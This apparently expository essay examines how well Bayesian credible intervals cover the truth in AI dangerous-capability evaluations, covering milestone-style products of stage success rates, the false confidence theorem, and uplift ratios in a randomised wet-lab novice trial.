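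For a dangerous-capability evaluation, three of the conditions are doubtful:

- The number of rates must stay fixed while the trials per rate grow. If one measured each of Stein's 100 means 100 times, the posterior would still be about one standard deviation too high and coverage would be about 83%. Cutting the shift to a tenth of a standard deviation would take 10,000 measurements of each mean.
- The true rates must stay away from 0 and 1. If the expected number of successes is around one, the posterior is far from normal, however many trials there are.
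- The gradient must not be zero. If all of Stein's means are zero, the sum of squares is at its minimum, and every equal-tailed interval misses it because every such interval starts above zero.

*On frequentist coverage errors of Bayesian credible sets in moderately high dimensions* (2018) shows that coverage can be close to the stated level even with many unknowns. It bounds the coverage error of credible rectangles, which give a range for every coefficient at once, in regression with many coefficients. The prior affects that bound only through how far it is from flat near the true values. But a rectangle has flat sides, and the result doesn't extend to a curved function such as a sum of squares.

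Fraser gives a starker example of the boundary condition, with one normal measurement of standard deviation 1 and a mean known to be at least zero. A flat prior on the allowed values gives a lower bound that is always above zero, so if the true mean is zero, the bound's coverage is zero at every claimed level, and more data don't help. But for the same problem, *On the frequentist coverage of Bayesian credible intervals for lower bounded means* (2008) finds that a two-sided 90% highest-density interval always has at least 85% coverage, because it can extend down to zero.

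When the conditions do hold, the coverage error of a one-sided bound for a curved functional with an ordinary smooth prior is proportional to 1/√n, so four times as many trials halve it. DiCiccio, Kuffner and Young (2015), in *Objective Bayes, conditional inference and the signed root likelihood ratio statistic*, explain that this leading error arises because the posterior mean of a standardised statistic differs slightly from its mean in repeated samples. A prior that removes this difference reduces the error to order 1/n. If the prior also matches the variances, the error falls to order n^(−3/2), though Ghosh shows that some models have no such prior.

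An equal-tailed interval has a coverage error of order 1/n even without a special prior. Shifting the interval up slightly adds misses on one side and removes nearly as many on the other. If the shift is 0.2 standard deviations, as in the circle example, a 95% interval lies entirely above the true value 3.9% of the time and below it 1.5% of the time, so its coverage is 94.5%. At a shift of half a standard deviation, coverage is still 92%, but intervals that are too high outnumber those that are too low by about ten to one.

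DiCiccio and colleagues assume continuous data. With counts, coverage also jumps, as it does for a single rate, and these orders of error don't describe those jumps.

### A prior matched to one functional

A matching prior is chosen so that credible bounds for one named functional have close to nominal coverage. Welch and Peers found the condition for a single unknown in 1963, Peers extended it to nuisance parameters in 1965, and Datta and Ghosh gave a form for general functionals in 1995. *Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial intervals for the difference between two binomial proportions* (2021) applies it to success rates. The prior π(p) must satisfy

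∂(π η₁)/∂p₁ + … + ∂(π ηₘ)/∂pₘ = 0, with

ηᵢ = vᵢ gᵢ / √(v₁g₁² + … + vₘgₘ²).

Here p is the set of all m success rates, and π(p) is their joint prior density. As before, gᵢ is the derivative of the functional with respect to pᵢ, and vᵢ = pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/nᵢ is the sampling variance of the observed share of successes on task i. At each point in the space of rates, η₁ to ηₘ are the components of an arrow. The equation requires that these arrows, weighted by the prior, neither spread out nor converge anywhere.

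With one rate and an increasing g, the derivative cancels and the equation reduces to π(p) × √(p(1 − p)) = constant. The solution is the Jeffreys prior, whatever g is. With two rates, g stays in the equation. If both rates have the same number of trials, these priors are solutions:

- For the difference p₁ − p₂: π ∝ √(v₁ + v₂) / (v₁v₂)
- For the product p₁p₂: π ∝ √(v₁p₂² + v₂p₁²) / (v₁v₂)

Where the two rates are equal, the second prior is the first multiplied by that common rate. Relative to the first prior, it therefore gives a pair of 10% rates a fifth of the weight it gives a pair of 50% rates. The first prior, which corrects the bias for a difference of rates, does not satisfy the equation for a product, so it leaves a bias in the chance of passing two stages. Independent Jeffreys priors, a common default, also do not satisfy the equation for a product, even when the two rates are equal.

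The prior for the difference also causes a practical problem when one group has no successes, as often happens with dangerous capabilities. The posterior then contains a factor of 1/p₁ near p₁ = 0, which makes its total probability infinite. *Bayesian, frequentist and fiducial intervals for the difference between two binomial proportions* nevertheless describes the posterior as proper, meaning that this total is finite.

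The equation usually has many solutions. Tibshirani (1989) showed their form when the functional is orthogonal to the nuisance parameters, which roughly means that errors in estimating the functional are uncorrelated with errors in estimating the nuisance parameters. The prior must then be the square root of the information about the functional, multiplied by any function of the nuisance parameters. Zhang and Kolassa (2008), in *A practical procedure to find matching priors for frequentist inference*, give the example of the ratio ψ of two exponential means. If λ is their geometric mean, both 1/ψ and 1/(ψλ) are matching priors. Without orthogonality, one generally has to solve the equation numerically. Zhang and Kolassa do this for one nuisance parameter and warn that the computation becomes heavy with more.

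Because there are so many solutions, one prior sometimes matches two quantities. Ghosh's example is a normal sample with unknown mean μ and standard deviation σ. Any prior that depends only on σ matches μ, and any prior of the form g(μ)/σ matches σ, so the prior 1/σ matches both. Such overlaps happen by luck, so an evaluator who publishes one posterior and lets readers compute any functional from it can't rely on them. *Discussion of "Objective Priors"* (2011) contrasts matching priors with more "general purpose" ones, which are designed to predict new observations well and don't require anyone to name a functional in advance.

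### Should a credible interval have to cover?

Fraser concludes that posterior probabilities from default priors are only a quick approximation to confidence, and that calling them probabilities when the approximation fails is misrepresentation. Lindley had concluded from the same theorem that the confidence argument was at fault.

The *Rejoinder* defends Fraser's view by imagining an oracle who sees the true parameter values behind a long series of analyses and counts how many published bounds are correct. Confidence bounds are correct at their stated rate whatever the true values are, but Bayesian bounds generally achieve this only if those values follow the prior. A regulator who reads hundreds of evaluation reports is in much the same position as the oracle but can't see the true values.

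The journal published four replies. Three share the title *Discussion of "Is Bayes Posterior just Quick and Dirty Confidence?"* (2011), one by Robert, one by Singh and Xie, and one by Tong Zhang. The fourth is Wasserman's *Frasian Inference* (2011).

Robert objects that coverage is the wrong target, because a credible interval describes what to believe given the observed data, not how the method would have done on other data. Robert adds that the numerical disagreement is usually small, between orders 1/√n and 1/n. This is fair for two or three rates with plenty of trials, but Stein's example shows that with many unknowns, the order of an error reveals little about its size. Robert is also unconvinced by matching priors, which are chosen to give credible intervals approximately their stated frequentist coverage. *Comments on "Confidence distribution, the frequentist distribution estimator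 of a parameter"* (2012) notes a common criticism that if imitating frequentist coverage is their sole purpose, using a Bayesian method seems pointless.

Singh and Xie take a middle position. They regard the agreement between credibility and coverage in the linear case as a mathematical coincidence and accept that the two differ more as nonlinearity increases, but they call it debatable whether anyone should be concerned.

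Zhang argues that coverage isn't enough. A method that ignores the data has exactly 95% coverage if it reports every possible value 95% of the time and an empty set otherwise. Zhang's more serious example has only two possible values of θ. If θ is 0, the measurement is normal around 0 with a large standard deviation, such as 10. If θ is 1, it is normal around 1 with a small one, such as 0.1. When θ is 1, the 95% confidence set built from Fraser's distribution contains both values about 95% of the time, so it usually rules out neither. Yet after a measurement of exactly 1, a Bayesian who started with even odds would be 99% sure that θ is 1. Zhang shows that a better set can have the same coverage without ever containing both values.

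According to Plante's *A reexamination of Stein's antifiducial example* (1984), two procedures for Stein's problem can produce the same set of values when the sample is large enough, even though one has coverage near zero and the other near 100%. Coverage alone therefore doesn't determine how much to trust one published interval.

Wasserman agrees with Fraser and thinks the problem is worse in high dimensions. When the unknown is an entire distribution function, the usual Bayesian band has a worst-case coverage of zero, while a simple frequentist band has guaranteed coverage. He also shows that Bayesian and frequentist methods can be combined. In one of his methods for predicting a new observation, the prior affects only the size of the region, and the coverage guarantee holds even if the prior is badly wrong.

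The strength of the Bayesian case depends on where the prior came from. If an evaluator has tested many comparable models and the prior describes how their true rates were distributed, the prior contains information, and leaving it out makes the intervals wider than necessary. Fraser accepts such a prior as legitimate and treats the decision to use it as a modelling question. Average coverage over that prior may then matter more than worst-case coverage, because the worst case might occur at a combination of rates that no real model has.

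This defence doesn't justify default priors, because a prior that is vague about every rate can be far from vague about a quantity computed from those rates. In the example of 100 tasks, independent uniform priors imply that the average of pᵢ² is about 33%, with a standard deviation of only 3 percentage points. They give a probability of roughly one in 400 to values as low as the true 25%. Average coverage over this prior is still exactly 95%, but the average includes hardly any cases like the one the evaluator faces. Few evaluators who choose a uniform prior for each task would say they were this confident about the whole suite before running any trials.

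## Success rates of chained stages and the false confidence they can produce

Evaluators sometimes test the stages of a long task separately and multiply the success rates to estimate the chance of completing the whole task. With independent uniform priors on the stages' success rates, the resulting 95% interval can have zero coverage even when the model never fails a trial, and the error understates the danger.

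### Why evaluators split long tasks

If a model completes a task in 1 of 400 attempts, an evaluator needs 400 runs on average to see one success. Suppose the task has two stages and the model passes each 5% of the time. In 100 runs of each stage, the evaluator can expect about five successes per stage, and the product of the two observed rates is an unbiased estimate of the end-to-end success rate. Its variance is about a tenth of the variance from 100 complete runs. Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, prove that splitting a task never increases the variance of the estimate if the agent must pass every stage in order. Their proof uses an approximate formula for the variance of a product, but the inequality also holds exactly.

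Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind introduced this approach to dangerous-capability evaluation in 2024, calling it the milestone method. They ran the agent ten times on each stage, starting each run from a state prepared for that stage, and gave each stage's success rate an independent uniform prior. They reported a 97.5% upper credible bound on the product of these rates. On a four-stage task called "Implement paper", two Gemini 1.0 models failed all their unguided runs at every stage, and the bound was just under 1 in 2,700.

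That bound is for one complete run, but a deployed agent may try many times. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, a follow-up from October 2026, uses the same record of forty failures to calculate how many attempts at individual stages an agent could make before its chance of finishing might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. The limit is 185 attempts if each failure sends the agent back to the start. The limit falls to 10 if the agent keeps every stage it has passed, because finishing then doesn't require an unbroken run of successes.

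### When the product is the wrong quantity

Højmark and colleagues tested the milestone method on ten tasks with two to eight stages, using GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each stage 100 times, starting later stages from the agent's own successful attempts at earlier ones. When they counted a run as a success only if the agent submitted every intermediate answer correctly and in order, the observed end-to-end rate lay outside the method's 97.5% interval for one of the ten tasks. When they graded only the final answer, the observed rate lay above the interval for seven of them.

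Two of the seven misses are by less than two percentage points, which is within the noise of 100 runs. Others are large. On a task about volumes of freon, the agent got the final answer right 91% of the time, but the milestone estimate was 56%, with an upper bound of 65%. The agent could reach the answer without passing through the chosen stages, and the product of the stage success rates doesn't count those routes.

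A hidden common cause can have the same effect. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* gives an example in which an agent either succeeds at everything in a campaign or fails at everything. If it succeeds in 10% of campaigns, separate tests of two stages will each show a rate of 10%. The product of those rates is 1%, but the agent completes both stages in 10% of campaigns. Prepared starting states may also differ from the states that an agent reaches by itself. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* avoids the hidden-cause problem by assuming that no stage's success rate in deployment ever exceeds its tested rate, whatever happened before, but the stage tests can't check this assumption.

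For stages that a model never passed, Phuong and colleagues had a human expert pick the first useful step from the model's ranked suggestions, and lowered the estimate according to that step's rank. Højmark and colleagues found that this method underestimated success even more. Each step multiplies the estimate by at most one half, even if nearly every suggestion would have worked.

In all these cases, the product of the stage rates is not the end-to-end success rate, and more trials only narrow the interval around the wrong number. The prior causes a separate error, even when the stages are independent, their order is fixed and the product equals the end-to-end rate.

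### Ten stages without a failure

Suppose a task has ten independent stages. An evaluator runs ten trials of each, with a uniform prior on each success rate, and all 100 trials succeed. The posterior for each rate pᵢ is Beta(11, 1), with density 11pᵢ¹⁰. The probability that −log pᵢ exceeds t is then the probability that pᵢ is below e⁻ᵗ, which is e⁻¹¹ᵗ, so −log pᵢ has an exponential distribution with rate 11. Adding ten independent exponentials gives a Gamma distribution:

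−log(p₁p₂…p₁₀) ~ Gamma(10), with rate 11.

The posterior for the negative natural log of end-to-end success has 2.5% and 97.5% points of 0.436 and 1.553. The 95% interval for end-to-end success therefore runs from e^(−1.553) to e^(−0.436), or from 21% to 65%. No other set of results gives a higher upper end, because changing any success to a failure would shift that stage's posterior towards lower rates.

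If the model's true success rate is 99% at each of the ten stages, its true end-to-end success rate is 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4%. The method cannot produce an interval that reaches that high, so its coverage is zero. Coverage is also zero whenever the true success rate at every stage is above about 95.7%.

The error grows with the number of stages:

| Stages | 95% interval if all ten trials of every stage succeed | True end-to-end success at 99% per stage | Coverage |
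|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 71.5% to 99.8% | 99.0% | 90% |
| 2 | 60.3% to 97.8% | 98.0% | 0% |
| 5 | 39.4% to 86.3% | 95.1% | 0% |
| 10 | 21.2% to 64.7% | 90.4% | 0% |
| 32 | 1.8% to 13.7% | 72.5% | 0% |

With two stages the interval narrowly misses the true value, but with ten it misses by 26 percentage points. The last row has as many stages as AISI's "The Last Ones", which one model completed in 6 of 10 attempts. If AISI had tested each step ten times and multiplied the posteriors, the whole interval would have been below 14%, even with a success on every test.

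Adding trials improves coverage only slowly. If ten stages each have a true success rate of 99%, then with fewer than 47 trials per stage, no interval can contain the true success rate of the whole chain. With 100 trials per stage, or 1,000 in all, coverage is still only about 22%.

### What the uniform priors assume about the product

Each uniform prior adds one imaginary failure, so ten stages add ten to a record that has no real failures. As in Stein's example, each stage's bias is small, but all the biases have the same sign. When the stage rates are high, using m stages with n trials each multiplies the typical estimate of the product by about e^(−m/n). With ten stages, this lowers the estimate by about 10% at 100 trials per stage and by more than half at ten trials per stage.

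The effect of the same assumption is visible before any trials. The product of ten independent uniform rates has a median of about 0.00006, or 1 in 16,000. The prior probability that end-to-end success exceeds 70% is about 7 in a trillion. A perfect record in 100 trials, ten per stage, raises this probability a billionfold, but only to 0.7%.

Suppose instead that the evaluator makes ten complete runs, all of which succeed, and puts a uniform prior directly on the end-to-end success rate. The posterior is Beta(11, 1), and the interval runs from 71% to 99.8%, which contains the true 90.4%. Coverage at that true value is about 94%.

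These two experiments provide the same evidence about end-to-end success. The probability of 100 successes in the stage tests is p₁¹⁰p₂¹⁰…p₁₀¹⁰, which equals (p₁p₂…p₁₀)¹⁰, the probability of ten successful complete runs. The difference between the intervals of 21% to 65% and 71% to 99.8% therefore comes entirely from the prior.

Jeffreys priors reduce the error but don't remove it, because they add half a failure per stage instead of one. After the same perfect record, the interval for the probability of passing all ten stages runs from about 37% to 85%, and coverage is still zero when the true success rate is 99% per stage.

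When every trial fails, uniform priors err in the other direction. For the Gemini models' forty failures on "Implement paper", the approach in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* implies a 97.5% confidence bound of about 1 in 16,600 for one complete run. The Bayesian bound is six times higher, at 1 in 2,700. The prior made the milestone method cautious for the weak models of 2024, but it leads the method to understate the danger from models that pass nearly every stage.

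### The probability of being below a threshold

A safety decision may depend on whether a capability has crossed a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70% end-to-end success, and an evaluator declares a model safe when the posterior probability of being below it exceeds 95%. After a perfect record on ten stages, that probability is 99.3%, and every other record gives a higher one. The evaluator will therefore declare every model safe, including one whose true rate is 90%.

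The false conclusion gets stronger with fewer trials. If the model succeeds in every trial, the posterior probability that its overall success rate is below 70% is 8% with 40 trials per stage, 78% with 20, 99.3% with ten and 99.99% with five. With no trials, the probability is only 7 in a trillion short of 1, so an evaluator who used this rule could clear a model without running it.

A stricter cutoff doesn't reliably fix this, because the right cutoff depends on the number of stages and trials. With a cutoff of 99.9%, a model with a 99% success rate at every stage is wrongly declared safe in about 26% of evaluations with ten trials per stage, but in under 1% of those with twenty.

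### Satellites and the false confidence theorem

Satellite operators have run into the same problem. They estimate how close two objects will pass and compute the probability of a collision from a normal distribution around the estimate. *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem* (Balch, Martin and Ferson, 2017) describes how noise in the tracking data affects this probability. If the estimate shows a miss, more noise at first raises the probability. With still more noise, the distribution becomes so spread out that little of it lies in the small region where the objects would collide, and the probability falls. Aerospace researchers call this probability dilution.

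Even when the best estimate is a direct hit, the computed probability of a collision is only

1 − e^(−R²/2S²),

where R is the combined radius of the objects and S the standard deviation of the position error in each direction. If S is ten times R, this is 0.5%. The operator will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites are safe, even if they are about to collide. Balch and colleagues say that errors this large are normal, since satellites measure metres and tracking errors are often hundreds of metres.

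A team at NASA allows for this by treating any probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this cutoff would flag 91% of head-on collisions when S is ten times R, 65% when it is twenty times R, and none once it exceeds about 34 times R.

They argue that the calculation treats ignorance as if it were real randomness. A random push from a faulty thruster really would make a collision less likely, but noise in the tracking data doesn't move either satellite.

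Their false confidence theorem generalises the point. If the posterior always has a density with a finite maximum, there is a false hypothesis to which it gives at least 99% probability in at least 99.9% of repeated experiments. A false hypothesis here is a set A that doesn't contain θ, the true value of all the unknowns. The same holds for any other probability and frequency below 100%.

The proof uses a number η that the posterior density stays below in 99.9% of experiments. In those experiments, a region around the true value θ with volume 0.01/η has posterior probability of at most 1%. Everything outside the region therefore has posterior probability of at least 99%, although the true value is inside. The proof works for any sample size, but a larger sample makes the density more peaked and the region smaller.

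Balch and colleagues conclude that frequentists are right to avoid assigning probabilities to fixed unknowns. Martin (2019), in *False confidence, non-additive beliefs, and valid statistical inference*, proposes replacing these probabilities with degrees of belief that needn't add up to one. An analyst with poor data could then give little support to both "collision" and "no collision".

### Is the prior at fault?

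Cunen, Hjort and Schweder (2020), in *Confidence in confidence distributions!*, accept that the satellite calculation misleads, but they attribute this more narrowly to combining a vague prior on the positions with a nonlinear quantity of interest, the distance. In their example, the true distance is 1.99, a collision occurs below 2, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2.5 in each direction. For an observed distance of 5, the Bayesian 90% interval runs from 2.01 to 9.57 and excludes a collision. They then compute a confidence distribution directly from the sampling distribution of the observed distance, as Fraser did for a circle, and its interval runs from 0 to 8.63.

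The ten-stage example supports this diagnosis, since the same evidence gives a good interval with a uniform prior on the product. Stage priors can also make the product uniform if each −log pᵢ has a Gamma distribution with shape 1/10 and rate 1. A perfect record on all ten stages then gives an interval of 71% to 99.8%. But this prior is neutral only about the full chain. It implies a median success rate of 99.94% for any single stage and about 80% for the first five stages combined.

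Commenters on a forum post, *The false confidence theorem and Bayesian reasoning*, defend the low collision probability by arguing that few pairs of satellites collide, so two about which one knows almost nothing probably won't. That is a good defence of a prior based on how often satellites collide. The equivalent defence for the ten-stage chain would need evidence that only about 7 in a trillion models exceed 70% end-to-end success, and no evaluator has such evidence. The chain's prior is even harder to defend because it treats the stages' success rates as independent. After a model has passed nine stages without a failure, most evaluators would expect it to do well on the tenth, but independent priors leave the tenth rate uniform.

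### Does the false hypothesis matter?

The theorem guarantees that an affected hypothesis exists, but that hypothesis may not matter in practice. One commenter compares the proof to drawing a tiny circle round a bullet hole and noting that, before the shot, anyone would have been almost sure the bullet would miss it. Carmichael and Williams (2018), in *An exposition of the false confidence theorem*, agree that the existence of such hypotheses is not worrying in itself. Balch and colleagues say analysts must check in each application whether the affected hypotheses are of practical interest.

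This is a fair objection to the theorem, and in many problems it is decisive. It fails for the ten-stage chain, where the false hypothesis is "end-to-end success is below 70%", because an evaluator would choose that threshold for safety reasons before the trials, without knowing the true rate.

Carmichael and Williams find the most extreme cases of false confidence among nonlinear functions of several unknowns. In one example, they estimate the product of the upper limits of two uniform distributions from a single observation of each. The true product is 10, but in practically every simulated data set, the range from 4 to 16 has less than half of the posterior probability.

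Martin (2024), in *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?*, identifies a class of hypotheses prone to false confidence when measurements are normal and priors are flat. If the true value lies on the curved edge of a convex region, the posterior probability that it lies outside the region tends to be too high. For example, this probability exceeds 95% in more than 5% of experiments. The combinations of stage rates whose product is at least a given value form a convex region, so "end-to-end success is below its true value" is a hypothesis of this kind.

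Martin's result gives the direction of the error but not its size, and it covers only the part due to curvature. With ten stages, 100 trials per stage and a true success rate of 90% at each, the posterior for the product is about 0.9 standard deviations too low. Curvature under a flat prior with normal data would account for only about 0.1 standard deviations. Most of the rest comes from the ten imaginary failures.

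## Ratios of success rates: uplift and relative risk

Unlike a product of success rates, which lies between 0 and 1, a ratio has no upper limit. If a task's success rate with AI is 20%, the uplift ratio is 10 when the rate without AI is 2%, and 200 when that rate is 0.1%. In both cases, 20 trials without AI will most likely produce no successes, so the data can barely distinguish a ratio of 10 from a ratio of 200. Credible intervals for ratios work well when both groups have several successes. When the group without AI has almost none, the intervals can miss badly, and when they miss, they understate the uplift.

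### The Active Site trial

The wet-lab study by Hong and colleagues is the largest public randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology. Active Site, a research nonprofit, ran it in the summer of 2025. The participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Active Site randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the best models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups received goals but no protocols. The main outcome was completing all three core tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and production of a harmless virus. Dropouts counted as failures.

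| Task | Successes with AI (of 77) | Successes without AI (of 76) | Ratio of rates (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 63 | 59 | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 53 | 42 | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 12 | 14 | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Virus production | 14 | 9 | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 8 | 5 | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 4 | 5 | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

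The intervals widen as successes become rarer, although the number of participants is the same in every row. When both success rates are low, the sampling variance of the log ratio is roughly 1/a + 1/b, where a and b are the numbers of successes in the two groups. For the main outcome, that is 1/4 + 1/5, and recruiting more people would narrow the interval only by producing more successes.

### Two ways to compute an interval

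The confidence intervals in the table use a method that Koopman published in 1984. For each candidate ratio, the method finds the pair of success rates that has this ratio and best fits the counts. For each group, it then squares the difference between the observed number of successes and the number expected at these rates, and divides by the binomial variance np(1 − p). The interval contains every candidate ratio for which the two results add up to at most 3.84, the 95% point of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom.

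For the main outcome, a candidate ratio of 2.62 gives best-fitting rates of 8.4% with AI and 3.2% without. The expected successes are then 6.4 and 2.4, compared with the observed 4 and 5. The two terms are 1.01 and 2.83, which add up to the cutoff of 3.84, so 2.62 is the upper end of the interval. Hong and colleagues call the interval "exact" in their methods section, but the cutoff comes from a large-sample approximation, so coverage is only approximately 95%.

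The simplest Bayesian analysis gives almost the same answer. With independent uniform priors, the posterior for the success rate is Beta(5, 74) with AI and Beta(6, 72) without it. Drawing from each posterior and dividing the first draw by the second gives an equal-tailed interval from 0.24 to about 2.66.

Hong and colleagues' Bayesian model is more ambitious. It is a logistic regression for every participant and task, in which the log-odds of success are the sum of three terms:

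- how easy the task is
- the effect of AI on that task, for participants who had AI
- the participant's general skill

The model estimates the five AI effects together by partial pooling, which pulls each towards their average. The researchers use 4,000 draws from the posterior to simulate outcomes for each participant and task, then calculate the ratio between the two groups. For the core sequence, the ratio has a posterior mean of 1.32 and a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

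On a logarithmic scale, the Bayesian interval is about half as wide as Koopman's. Narrowing Koopman's interval that much would require nearly four times as many participants. The Bayesian interval is narrower because the model uses 279 successes at individual tasks, while Koopman's interval uses nine completions of the core sequence. Because the AI group did better on four tasks out of five, the estimate moves from 0.79, a slight harm, to 1.32, a modest benefit.

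Using individual tasks in this way requires a good model of how they relate. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, describes the chance of completing all three core tasks as the product of the three task rates. That product is 2.0% with AI and 1.2% without, but the observed completion rates are 5.2% and 6.6%. The same people tended to succeed at several tasks, partly because virus production required success at cell culture and partly because some participants were more able.

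Cross-validation, which scores a model on data left out of the fitting, strongly supports the skill term. The hierarchical model scores −309.0 with it and −362.7 without it (higher is better). The evidence for partial pooling is much weaker, because a model with skill terms but separate AI effects scores almost as well, at −310.8. Hong and colleagues describe their priors as weakly informative. They found that four versions of the model gave broadly similar pooled estimates but different results for individual tasks.

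### What would count as a repetition

If Active Site repeated the trial many times with new novices, the same tasks and the same AI models, about 95% of Koopman's intervals would contain the true ratio of completion rates. This coverage doesn't depend on how AI affects other tasks.

For the hierarchical interval, the 95% refers to repetitions in which the task difficulties, AI effects and participants' skills are also redrawn from the model's prior. If those quantities are fixed at their real values, coverage could be above or below 95%. If AI helps with most tasks but has an unusual effect on one, partial pooling will pull the estimate for that task towards the others.

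Hong and colleagues also predict a ratio of 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62, for a hypothetical new task with new participants. (Koopman's interval has the same upper end by coincidence.) A repetition would now also have to include a new task drawn from the same population as the original five. But the researchers chose those five to model one particular workflow, so it is unclear what this population is. They also describe the result as the effect on a "typical" task and as an upper limit on average uplift, which are different quantities because the effect on a single new task can be far from the average.

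In its general summary, Active Site writes that its "confidence intervals are wide" and that uplift for the average novice lies between 0.69 and 2.4. Those figures are the bounds of the credible interval from the hierarchical model, so a reader who knows the standard meaning of "confidence interval" will assume a coverage guarantee that nobody has established.

Neither sense of repetition includes using better AI models. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the notebooks and chat transcripts from the trial. Of the 60 participants in the AI group who requested materials for cloning, 27 used the wrong DNA fragments in their last attempt. The mid-2025 models made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models do not make. A new trial with 2026 models would therefore estimate a different ratio, and the old interval could exclude it even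 if the statistics were sound.

### The same result as a ratio and as a difference

Before the trial, its designers assumed completion rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. Experts and skilled forecasters predicted 27.0% with AI and 12.0% without. The implied ratios, 2.15 and 2.25, lie inside all the intervals above for the core sequence and for a new task, so the trial didn't rule out the relative uplift that people had expected.

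The study did rule out the difference that forecasters expected. Hong and colleagues report a difference of −1.4 percentage points (95% confidence interval −9.9 to 6.9), whereas the two predictions imply gains of 22 and 15 points. The forecasters had greatly overestimated how many novices would finish at all.

The choice of scale matters because people use these results to estimate risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters associated a future finding of fivefold uplift with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. In a post for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's co-authors instead gives a gain of 15 percentage points as an example of larger uplift. Fivefold uplift would add 26 percentage points to a base rate of 6.6%, but less than half a point to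 a base rate of 0.1%. Evaluators should therefore report both success rates with any ratio.

### Why no finite interval can always cover a ratio

Suppose an evaluator runs 20 trials with AI and 20 without. Each group can have 0 to 20 successes, so there are 21 × 21 = 441 possible results, and any method assigns one interval to each. If all 441 intervals have finite upper ends, let M be the largest upper end. When the true ratio of success rates is above M, no interval contains it, so coverage is zero.

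The argument doesn't depend on the prior or on whether the method is Bayesian. With uniform priors, the largest upper end, M, occurs after 20 successes with AI and 20 failures without it. Since the success rate with AI can't exceed 1, the ratio can't exceed 1/p₀, where p₀ is the success rate without AI. The lower end of the equal-tailed interval for p₀ after 20 failures is 0.12%, so M is at most about 830. An exact calculation gives 792. M rises roughly in proportion to the number of trials without AI, reaching about 3,000 with 76 such trials.

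A ratio of two normal means has the same difficulty, commonly known as Fieller's problem. Suppose y₁ and y₀ are measurements of the two means, each with standard deviation σ. If the true ratio is θ, then y₁ − θy₀ has mean zero and variance σ²(1 + θ²). Fieller's solution, from a 1954 paper, contains every θ that satisfies

(y₁ − θy₀)² ≤ 1.96² σ² (1 + θ²).

This set has exactly 95% coverage at every true ratio. It is a finite interval if y₀ is more than 1.96 standard deviations from zero, and unbounded if y₀ is closer. For example, with y₁ = 3, y₀ = 1 and σ = 1, it contains all ratios above 0.66 or below −2.77. When neither measurement is clearly different from zero, the set can contain every possible ratio.

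Guaranteed coverage requires these unbounded sets, even though they look absurd. Gleser and Hwang proved in 1987 that, in this problem and a wide class of related ones, any method that always gives a finite interval has a worst-case coverage of zero. A Bayesian analysis with flat priors on the two means always gives a finite interval. True denominators of 0.001 and 0.000001 produce practically identical data, although the ratios differ by a factor of 1,000, so no finite interval computed from such data can be long enough for every case.

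The result matters less if the evaluator knows a lower bound on the denominator. If at least 5% of novices can do a task without AI, the ratio can't exceed 20, and a finite interval can have its stated coverage. Uplift studies of dangerous capabilities often lack a useful lower bound, because novices almost never complete the tasks of most concern without AI.

### Coverage when success without AI is rare

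The ceiling of 792 matters even though few evaluators expect uplift that large, because an interval reaches it only after the most extreme result. For ordinary results, the upper end is much lower. The next table gives exact coverage for 20 trials in each group when the true success rate with AI is 20%. Both Bayesian intervals are equal-tailed and use independent priors for the two rates.

| True rate without AI | True ratio | Uniform priors | Jeffreys priors | Koopman |
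|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 10 | 93.2% | 96.8% | 94.1% |
| 1% | 20 | 91.5% | 97.2% | 94.9% |
| 0.5% | 40 | 89.4% | 95.8% | 91.2% |
| 0.2% | 100 | 89.4% | 96.1% | 96.1% |
| 0.1% | 200 | 36.3% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| 0.05% | 400 | 0.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |

For all three methods, every interval in this table that misses the true ratio lies entirely below it. If a model multiplies the success rate by 200, an evaluator who uses uniform priors will report an interval that understates the uplift in nearly two cases out of three.

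The upper end of the interval for a ratio depends on how small the rate without AI might be. Twenty failures barely constrain that rate from below, so the prior largely determines the upper end. Suppose 4 of 20 trials succeed with AI and none of 20 without. The 95% interval then extends up to 188 with uniform priors, about 8,500 with Jeffreys priors and infinity with Koopman's method. The uniform prior acts like an extra success in each group, which has the most effect in the group with no real successes and so lowers the ratio. Jeffreys priors add only half a success and leave much more probability on rates near zero.

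Agresti and Min reached a similar conclusion in *Frequentist Performance of Bayesian Confidence Intervals for Comparing Proportions in 2 × 2 Contingency Tables* (2005). They studied the coverage of Bayesian intervals for differences, ratios and odds ratios at fixed true rates, using several families of priors. For ratios and odds ratios, they prefer equal-tailed intervals to highest-density ones, which depend on the choice of scale. They recommend Jeffreys priors to protect against very poor coverage when the effect is large. With small samples, intervals from more informative priors, including uniform ones, tended to do worse than Koopman-type intervals, which performed well throughout.

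This recommendation reverses the one for an upper bound on a single dangerous success rate, where the uniform prior is safer than Jeffreys. The uniform prior is no longer cautious when the rate is in the denominator, because a high estimate of novices' unaided success rate lowers the estimate of how much the AI helps. Simulations that draw the true rates from a uniform prior, as Bowyer and colleagues do for odds ratios, will hardly show the problem, because such draws rarely include rates near 0.1%.

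If we look only at the nine completions in the Active Site trial, the choice of method matters little. Four and five successes are few, but enough to keep both rates away from zero.

### Odds ratios and other measures of uplift

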